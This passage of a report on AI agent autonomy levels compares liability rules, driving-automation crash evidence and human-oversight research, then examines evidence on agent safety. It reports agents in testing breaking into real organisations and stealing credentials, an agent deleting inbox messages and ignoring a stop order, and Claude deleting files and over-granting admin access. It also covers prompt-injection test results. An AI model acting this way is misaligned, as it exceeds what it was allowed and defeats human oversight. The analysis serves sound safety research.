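| AI Act, Article 14, if the agent were high-risk | Acceptable if reviewers understand the agent and can override and stop it | Acceptable if somebody can also monitor it | Probably not acceptable |
| GDPR, Article 22, if a refusal has significant effects | Outside the article if the employee really decides | Needs an exception, usually with human review on request | Needs an exception, usually with human review on request |
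| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Recommended for high-stakes or irreversible payments | Suitable for routine refunds | Useful for small refunds, alongside monitoring |

NIST, the US standards agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that emphasizes security, identity and how agents from different suppliers work together. Identity matters for responsibility because a company that can verify which agent made a payment, and on whose authority, has a better chance of tracing a mistake. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had already included a scale from no automation to autonomy in their 2022 AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and have been drafting separate guidance on human oversight. Like J3016, the scale is descriptive and assigns no liability.

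### The employee whose name is in the log

Suppose seven employees share the refund company's 10,000 daily approvals. Each handles about 1,430, of which about 7 are wrong. An employee who catches 60% of them still approves about 3 wrong decisions a day, or roughly 600 in a working year. Whenever one of these causes trouble, the company can produce a log showing that she approved it.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this kind of position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame. A light on their control panel suggested that a valve was closed,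 but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A refund reviewer is in a similar position if her screen doesn't show that the customer has already received a replacement.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies assign to them. The requirement can also make a faulty system seem safe enough to use. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* describes the same attitude, that with a human checking, "I don't have to worry about AI anymore". Before deployment, Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. For the refund company, that would mean measuring the reviewers' catch rate first.

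Problems also arise when no named person is responsible. A wrong refund may involve the model's developer, the supplier that built the agent, the engineer who connected it to the payment system and the manager who set its limit. Interface discusses this as the "many hands" problem. If each can blame another, the customer may get nothing. Naming a responsible person gives the customer and the regulator somebody to question. It also gives that person a strong reason to object to a bad arrangement before it starts.

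The Automated Vehicles Act is one possible model for naming a responsible person without blaming them for things they couldn't control. Regulations may require a self-driving company to nominate an individual, with their consent, to be responsible for the safety information it gives the government. If the company gives false information, the nominee is guilty as well, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. In the refund company, the equivalent would be the manager who chose the $200 limit and decided how many reviewers to hire. An employee can fairly be held responsible for one $2,000 refund that she had ten minutes to check, but hardly for her share of 10,000 small ones.

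### Moving liability to the developer

Interface proposes a five-level scale on which liability moves from the user towards the developer as the agent's autonomy rises. The developer includes everyone who builds the model or the software around it. Interface argues that people should answer for harm they can prevent, and a user who can't see or change what an agent is doing can't prevent much. The threat of liability would also encourage developers to offer approval steps, activity logs and off-switches. Interface suggests that at level 5, courts or lawmakers might even consider strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm no matter how careful it was.

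In its summary, Interface says responsibility begins to shift away from the user at level 3, but its fuller discussion leaves it mainly with the user at levels 1 to 3. Interface also reports that the Automated Vehicles Act makes users liable when they are "in charge", although the Act protects the user-in-charge.

A bigger difficulty is that a company can often change its agent's level with a setting, while a car owner can't turn a level 2 feature into a level 4 one. Suppose half of the refund agent's 50 daily mistakes are wrong refusals, each costing a customer $100. Without approval, customers lose $2,500 a day. Reviewers who spend 15 seconds on each claim cost the company $1,250 a day. If they catch 60% of mistakes, customers lose $1,000 instead. A company that has to compensate its customers pays $2,250 with approval and $2,500 without it, so it keeps the reviewers. If the developer became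 liable when nobody approved the payments, the company could dismiss the reviewers and pay nothing.

Interface warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to be "off the hook", and it wants neither side to escape responsibility entirely. It also expects users to take more care in choosing an agent than drivers need to take in choosing an authorised car, because no authority has vouched for the agent's safety.

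Courts may not let a company blame its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

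Dividing liability by task would avoid rewarding the company for removing its reviewers. Similarly, under the Automated Vehicles Act, the government can't penalise the self-driving entity when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule if the cause was wholly the licensed operator's failure to meet its own requirements. For refunds, the supplier would be liable if its software paid $900 despite a $200 limit, and the company would be liable if it had raised the limit to $1,000 and removed the reviewers.

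The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon give some victims a more direct claim against developers. It covers software sold after 9 December 2026 and doesn't require the victim to prove negligence. But it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer whose $40 refund the agent wrongly refused will still have to claim against the shop.

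## What driving and other automation show about levels and safety

British law moves responsibility from the driver to a company at about level 3, but that shift doesn't show whether crashes become rarer as the level rises. Cars are well suited to studying this because police, insurers and regulators all keep crash records.

The records don't show safety improving steadily from one level to the next. Automatic emergency braking, which counts as level 0, prevents many crashes, and there is no convincing evidence that level 2 systems prevent more. US crash reports contain too little about level 3 to judge its safety. Waymo's level 4 taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, although the level of automation may not be the reason.

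### Level 2 cars and the same cars without it

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has studied whether level 2 systems reduce crashes. *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024) compared Nissan Rogues and BMWs that had a level 2 system with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking or steering a drifting car back into its lane. The crash data came from police reports in 17 states between 2013 and 2022, and the mileage from odometer readings. Cicchino adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year.

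The table shows the crash rate per mile of cars with level 2 automation divided by the rate of cars with crash avoidance alone. A ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Cars and crashes | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
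| BMW, leaving the lane | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

Other differences in the cars or their owners probably explain at least part of the apparent benefit of Nissan's system in the first column. Nissans with the system also crashed less on slow local roads, by an even larger margin, although drivers seldom use level 2 there. The system was an optional extra, so careful drivers may have been more likely to buy it. Some of the cars may also have had better headlights, since the gap in lane departures was widest after dark. Cicchino concludes that level 2 should count as a convenience until there is strong evidence that it improves safety.

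This doesn't prove that level 2 has no benefit. Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not whether it was on when they crashed. In another study that Cicchino cites, 28% of the cars equipped with General Motors' level 2 system never used it, so the results could understate a real benefit. The Nissans with level 2 had only 69 lane-departure crashes on highways. Both manufacturers in Cicchino's study have since replaced these early designs.

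The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. Nissans with it hit the car in front about half as often on highways as Nissans without it (a ratio of 0.51), which matches estimates from other manufacturers' cars. Earlier insurance studies, which Cicchino also summarises, found that BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, had 25% fewer, and adding level 2 brought no further reduction. The apparent gain from level 1 is doubtful, because BMW fitted a better version of emergency braking to the cars with adaptive cruise control.

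Simple comparisons of crashes per mile can make level 2 systems look much safer than they are. In 2021, American interstates carried 26% of all miles driven but had only 10% of the crashes, so the crash rate on other roads was about three times as high. A system used only on interstates would appear to cut crashes by two thirds even if it did nothing. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's published figures for the amount of highway driving, the gap between crash rates with and without Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, narrowed.

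### Autopilot and inattentive drivers

At level 2, the driver has to notice whatever the system misses. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated how well drivers did this with Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. Many turned out to be another driver's fault or unrelated to Autopilot. In 211 of the 956 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

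For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of what the driver did, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. NHTSA concluded that the requirements were too weak for a system that could operate so freely, and called Tesla an outlier among makers of level 2 systems. Autopilot also resisted the driver's attempts to steer and switched off its own steering if the driver persisted, which may have discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. Other systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed.

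The investigation gives strong evidence about how supervision failed, but it doesn't show whether cars crash more or less often with Autopilot on. Tesla mostly learned of crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to American police set off airbags. The investigators also started from crashes, so they didn't count the times when a driver noticed a hazard and braked in time.

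Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. By the end of 2025, 99% had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay attention. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry into the recall.

NHTSA has also investigated Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that Tesla classes as level 2 because the driver must still supervise it. In March 2026 it moved one of these inquiries to a stage that usually precedes a recall and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found federal records of three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving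 was reported as engaged, but the public versions are redacted.

Cameras that watch the driver don't fully solve the problem. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examines two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford using its hands-free level 2 system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Another driver just ahead had swerved around the obstruction moments earlier.

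In the first crash, the Ford's driver was looking mostly at the dashboard screen, but each brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. In the second, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone. The camera couldn't distinguish someone watching the road from someone looking at a phone held in front of it.

Systems at the same level also differ in how quickly they react to an inattentive driver. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a test driver looked away from the road with both hands off the wheel. Lexus's system gave visible and audible alerts after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven other systems hadn't given both kinds of alert after 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels almost half a kilometre. All of these systems are level 2, so a buyer can't judge from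 the level alone how well a car checks on its driver.

### Level 3 in the crash reports

Manufacturers have had to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA since 2021. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 of these crashes, from July 2021 to June 2025. Only four involved level 3 vehicles, all prototypes. The analysis doesn't include mileage, so the low count could reflect safe cars or very little driving. Espeland makes no claims about safety.

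The reports also show why a count of incidents can mislead. Crashes of automated cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and the share with no safety driver aboard rose from 14% to 84%. These numbers don't show that removing the safety driver made the cars more dangerous, because companies were also driving many more miles without one. A fleet that drives ten times as far can have more crashes even if each mile is safer.

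### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo publishes both crashes and mileage. By June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares them with human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
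| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. All the figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

Waymo estimates human crash rates from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, which matters because busy districts have more crashes. The human rate of injury crashes in the San Francisco comparison is 6.71 per million miles, more than three times Phoenix's 1.95, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix.

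Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, and this adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The company doesn't adjust the other two rows.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of newer cars with modern safety features. The taxis' own modern safety features therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

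Waymo has an interest in the result, but it works from crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, publishes its data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or speeding, so a careful, sober driver would presumably do better than that average. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

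The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and people have, using reports from every company that files them. Its results agree with the reductions at intersections, but the method can't show how often any company's cars crash.

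### Why the level may not be the cause

Waymo's record is good evidence that its service is safer than average human driving on the streets where it operates, but much weaker evidence that level 4 makes a car safe. The company chooses its cities, and its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz (2026). The cars can also call on remote assistance, which Waymo says has helped it expand safely.

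A car's safety may also influence its level. Before Waymo releases a new version of its driving system for use without a driver, it tests the system and assembles a formal argument that the risk is acceptable. Its cars are at level 4 partly because the company had already judged them safe enough. If another company designed a less safe car to drive without supervision, that car would also be level 4 under J3016.

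Waymo's figures compare its cars with different cars driven by people, so they can't separate the effect of removing the driver from the effects of the software, sensors, maps and staff. A fair test of the level of autonomy itself would run the same car on the same streets with and without an attentive person supervising it.

Still, the level probably affects safety somewhat. A level 2 car relies on a person to notice what the system misses, and the Autopilot crashes show how that can fail. A level 4 car doesn't rely on a person's attention, but it also has no driver who might catch a mistake. Which is safer depends on how well the system drives without help.

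Safety also depends on where the system works. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* deals with how insurers should set prices when a service moves into new conditions, because a record from dry streets in Phoenix is only a partial guide to driving in snow in another city.

### Losing track and taking over

Psychologists and engineers were studying how people supervise machines long before level 2 cars existed. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task and decision software that did more of the work for some participants than for others. When the software failed, people who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and had more trouble taking over. Researchers call this understanding "situation awareness", and they call the difficulty of taking over without it the "out-of-the-loop"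 problem.

A related problem is complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found that people check an automated system less when it has worked well for a long time, especially if they have other tasks to do. This is a reasonable way to divide attention while the system works, but it means that improving a system can make its remaining failures harder to catch, because the person supervising it has more reason to focus on other tasks.

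A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as flying, air traffic control and running industrial processes. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that order matched the order of the results. A tau of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

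| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved people's performance in routine conditions but worsened it when they had to take over. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.03 for the decline). In five of the nine experiments on taking over, people did worse after more automation. Three showed practically no relationship, and one showed the opposite. These correlations measure how consistently performance changed, so a company can't use them to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect.

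The researchers found the sharpest trade-off where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over. People who still choose the action seem to keep a better grasp of what is happening. But the evidence for the −0.90 correlation is weak, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured how people took over. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts such as pilots or controllers.

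Later researchers have disputed how far these findings apply. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis chose its experiments by reasonable criteria, but doubt that such data can predict performance in a system as complex as a real industrial plant. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results. David Kaber pointed out that individual experiments on levels of automation are inconsistent. Wickens, who helped write the meta-analysis, answered in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that changes to the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

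Research on drivers suggests that what people do with their free attention matters as much as the automation. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed earlier studies and found that drivers using automation had worse situation awareness than in manual driving when they did something else at the same time. According to the review, highly automated driving is very different from adaptive cruise control because it lets the driver turn to other tasks. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe the findings on level 2 automation as mixed. Some studies reported that drivers looked away from the road much more, while others did not.

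The laboratory results and the crash investigations both show that a person who has had nothing to do for an hour is a poor backup for a system that needs help in five seconds.

### What carries over to the office

The refund agent can hold a payment until an employee is free, so nobody has to respond within five seconds. Much of the danger at levels 2 and 3 comes from the driver having to understand a situation and act on it almost at once, so the ability to wait is office software's greatest advantage over a car.

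The extra time is useful only if somebody knows there is a problem. A driver who misses a stopped lorry finds out immediately, but an employee who misses a wrong $40 refund may never find out, and will then have one more reason to trust the agent. Complacency could therefore last longer in an office than on a road, because people notice fewer of the mistakes.

The out-of-the-loop problem also applies to company agents, but it unfolds more slowly. If the refund agent stopped working for a day, the company's seven reviewers would need about 20 working days to settle that day's requests by hand, at five minutes a claim. That assumes they remember the returns policy perfectly, and they might not if they had spent the past year approving the agent's proposals.

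Employees could maintain the skill by settling some claims without seeing the agent's answer. At five minutes each, 100 random claims a day would take about one person's working day. Employees would still choose the action, which the 2014 meta-analysis suggests is the part that matters most. The company could also compare their decisions with the agent's on the same claims, as in a shadow-mode trial.

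That approach would avoid the mistake of comparing highway miles with city miles. Suppose the agent settles simple claims and gets 0.5% of them wrong, while employees handle the difficult ones and get 3% wrong. These rates wouldn't show that the agent is more accurate, because employees might do just as well on the simple claims. They also wouldn't show that the company should let the agent settle the difficult ones alone.

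Refund agents also lack the records that make Waymo's comparison possible. American states collect crash reports and mileage for millions of ordinary drivers, so a new driving service can be compared with them. Few companies are likely to know how often their employees decided refunds wrongly before they introduced an agent. A company that wants to know whether its agent is an improvement should measure its employees' error rate while they are still doing the work.

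## What is known about levels and safety in AI agents

Nobody has yet shown that an AI agent's autonomy level predicts how much harm the agent will do. The published evidence consists of lists of incidents, vendors' figures and a few experiments. Existing comparisons suggest that the choice of model and the quality of the checks can matter more than the level. In one test, Claude Code with its permission checks switched off resisted attacks better than OpenAI's Codex did with an automated reviewer.

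### What a fair test would need

An insurer might be deciding whether to charge more for a refund agent that pays by itself within limits (Reavis's level 3) than for one that needs approval for every payment (level 1). It would first need to find agents that do comparable work, because companies may give the most autonomy to agents with harmless jobs, such as sending meeting reminders. Agents at high levels could then have a good record even if autonomy made every job more dangerous.

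Somebody would also have to record each agent's level before anything went wrong, because an investigator who already knows that an agent deleted a database is likely to conclude that it had too much autonomy.

An agent's recorded level of autonomy should match how people oversee it in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real level is higher than its documents indicate. It recommends checking this with evidence such as review times, rejection rates and tests with planted errors. For agents that hand difficult cases to a person, it recommends measuring how soon the person responds, how long they need to take control competently, and what the agent does in the meantime.

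Finally, the insurer would have to measure harms relative to the amount of work done, such as wrong refunds per 10,000 claims. The data would have to include agents that never had an incident. Otherwise, the insurer couldn't tell whether the agents that caused harm differed from the rest.

### Ten incidents without a comparison group

The Cloud Security Alliance examined ten events from early 2026 and concluded that breaking its capability limits predicted incidents. Two of the ten were research demonstrations, which prove that an attack is possible but are weak evidence of how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because researchers choose which agent to attack.

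The Alliance assigned the levels after the events and had no comparison group of agents without incidents. An invented example shows why the second problem is serious. Suppose 1,000 agents are in use, 900 of them exceed the limits, and ten have an incident:

| | Agents | Agents with an incident | Share with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the limits | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Stays within the limits | 100 | 1 | 1% |

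Nine of the ten incidents involve agents that exceeded the limits, but 900 of the 1,000 agents exceeded them, so the incident rate was 1% whether or not an agent did. If only 100 agents had exceeded the limits, the same ten incidents would mean that those agents were 81 times as likely as the others to have one. Readers can't tell these cases apart from a list of incidents, because it leaves out the other 990 agents.

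Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports on a survey by the Alliance and the vendor Token Security. Two thirds of the organisations surveyed had suffered a cybersecurity incident related to AI agents in the past year, with effects that included exposed data, disrupted operations and financial losses.

That figure counts organisations, so it doesn't give the risk from a single agent. A company with 550 agents, each with a 0.2% chance of an incident in a year, would have about a 67% chance of at least one. Another company could have the same overall risk from two or three very dangerous agents. To compare the risk at different levels, researchers would need to know how many agents each company had at each level and which ones caused the incidents.

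### Incidents and the oversight behind them

Individual incidents can still reveal how an oversight arrangement fails. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into real organisations without being prompted by a person. According to *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*, the agents' unauthorised actions included uploading malicious packages to a public repository, adopting fake identities and stealing credentials. OpenAI took three days to trace the breach of Hugging Face to its own agents. Hugging Face later briefed 650 corporate security chiefs on what had happened.

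In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models also discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. An autonomy level based on how often a person approves the agent's actions would not have revealed this mistake.

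Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A company that recorded autonomy levels based on written instructions would have classed this agent as requiring approval before action, although nothing in the software enforced that.

In another case, a user let Anthropic's Claude Cowork clean up a desktop but couldn't see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail their users, includes this case and explains why such problems could become more common as autonomy rises. An agent that doesn't need input at each step leaves people fewer chances to intervene, and one that works across several applications has more opportunities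 to exceed the user's request. These are good reasons to expect more harm at higher levels of autonomy, but the size of the increase still has to be measured.

Researchers should count both dangerous attempts, which show how the agent behaves, and actual harm, which shows how well the whole arrangement works. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an employee asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped Claude in both cases, so a study that counted only actual harm would miss them.

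### Anthropic's flagged sessions

Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is closer to a fair test. If the difference is real, auto mode was safer despite involving less human approval.

To produce these figures, Anthropic had a model grade each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm: overwriting a scratch file would score 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or more, but auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

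The greatest difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the same gap could appear if the two modes were equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious, unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Sessions flagged, including all the harmful ones | 1,000 | 2,625 |
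| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if the safety systems often flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous command. These sessions would look alarming but contain no harm, so they would lower auto mode's percentage. The bias could also run the other way, in which case auto mode would be even safer than it appears. Anthropic could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many sessions ran in each mode and how many of those it flagged, and by grading a random sample of the unflagged ones.

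The data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it for training and analysis, and users chose their own mode.

The grading may contain errors too. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless sessions for serious harm in both modes, the true rates would be about 4.4% and 0.4%, an even wider gap. Such errors therefore can't explain auto mode's advantage, but errors more common in one mode could. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the model's grades, or whether the model could identify which mode a session had used.

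The label "manual approval" may also be misleading. Manual mode keeps even the broadest standing rules that let shell commands run without a prompt, while auto mode sets those aside. Some of the harm under manual approval may therefore have come from commands that nobody had approved individually.

This comparison also comes from Anthropic, which published it to support making auto mode the default. The company reports that business customers who use the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The safety figures may be correct despite Anthropic's commercial interest, but outside researchers would need access to the sessions to check them.

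### The same attacks under different settings

A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs avoids several of these problems. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered malicious instructions, for example on a web page, and ran each one ten times. In real use, a successful attack could have led to stolen data, financial fraud or other irreversible harm. The testers gave every agent the same scenarios, chose the permission settings beforehand, and counted both failed and successful attacks.

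| Agent and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code in auto mode | 0% |
| Codex with full access | 19.03% |
| Codex with automated review | 5.83% |

The Claude Code tests in auto mode used Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Codex tests used GPT-5.6 Sol. All four models date from July 2026 or earlier, and both companies have since released newer ones.

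Adding a reviewer to Codex reduced successful attacks from 137 in 720 to 42, or by about 69%. The setting was therefore a useful predictor of safety in this test for a company that had already chosen Codex. But Claude Code without permission checks resisted attacks far better than Codex with them, so a buyer who compared the two products only by their settings would have chosen the less resistant one.

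Anthropic paid for the test and published the results in its announcement. However, Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It had also refined the attacks against an earlier Claude model, which may have made the test harder for Claude than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test didn't include the two companies' browser extensions, and including them might have changed the results. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

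The 720 attempts also provide less evidence than 720 different scenarios would, because they are ten runs each of 72 scenarios. If all ten runs of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, a perfect score shows only, at 95% confidence, that attacks would succeed in fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios. The test also covered deliberate attacks, not honest mistakes such as a wrong refund, and it had no condition in which a person approved each action.

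### An independent comparison with people

Yan's experiment did include people, and it had no funding from a vendor or other institution. Some participants approved every action, others wrote their own rules, and 44 worked with an automated reviewer. This reviewer was a model that had judged the agent's 18 actions in advance. It allowed 8 and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request.

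| Oversight | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions stopped | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model refers some actions to a person | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules decide or refer | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who had to approve every action stopped a slightly larger share of the unrequested actions than people who worked with the automated reviewer. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of at least eight points either way, so it may well be due to chance.

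The automated reviewer and the participants' own rules led to almost the same number of prompts, so a scale based on how often people intervene would place them close together. But the share of unrequested actions that people stopped was about 14 percentage points higher with the reviewer. That difference is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, so asking users about this wouldn't show which arrangement protects them best.

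The experiment doesn't test how well automated review works when the reviewer misses something, because its automated reviewer referred every unrequested action to a person. In ordinary use, an agent with a weaker reviewer would carry out some of those actions without anyone seeing them. The study was also a scripted simulation that lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money or messages.

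*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines how people supervise agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Participants avoided some of the manipulation without recognising it, but supervising the agent narrowed their attention and made them less aware of the manipulation. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing what it did. A person can therefore watch an agent throughout a task, as some scales require, and still miss manipulative designs or some of the agent's actions.

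### Nearly a million actions

Much larger datasets exist, but they don't record whether harm occurred. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a program or sending an email. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for how much harm it could cause and, separately, for how independently the agent seemed to be acting. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings. Some of the groups with high ratings were:

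| Kind of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that computer systems are working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

In these examples, the agents with more autonomy do less risky work. Anthropic selected groups with extreme scores, and the pattern doesn't hold for all the data. One group, which hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software features, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, though Anthropic suspects that many such cases were security tests. Across the whole sample, few groups combined high risk with high autonomy.

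The ratings can't show whether autonomy predicts harm, because "risk" here means a model's judgment of what could go wrong, not harm that occurred. They do support the concern about comparable work, since an insurer that compared agents that trade cryptocurrency with agents that retrieve medical records would be comparing different jobs as well as different degrees of autonomy.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But some customers may have people check the work later, outside the data Anthropic can see. Human involvement appeared less common when the work was harder, falling from 87% of calls for the simplest goals to 67% for the most complex.

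Human involvement may not be much of a check. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, conducted before its programming experiment. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user only answered "yes" or "no" or told the agent to fix whatever hadn't worked. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. Both might count as a "human in the loop" in data like Anthropic's.

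Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. But an agent may make hundreds of calls to finish one job, and at that average rate, a job with 200 calls would include one or two irreversible ones. The share also depends heavily on the kind of work. Anthropic cites emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The refund agent does this at the end of every claim, so at least one of its six steps, or about 17%, is irreversible.

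The refund company should be especially cautious about applying these averages to its agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and customer service for only a few per cent. Tasks with many steps also affected the averages more, because Anthropic sampled individual calls rather than whole tasks.

### What developers disclose

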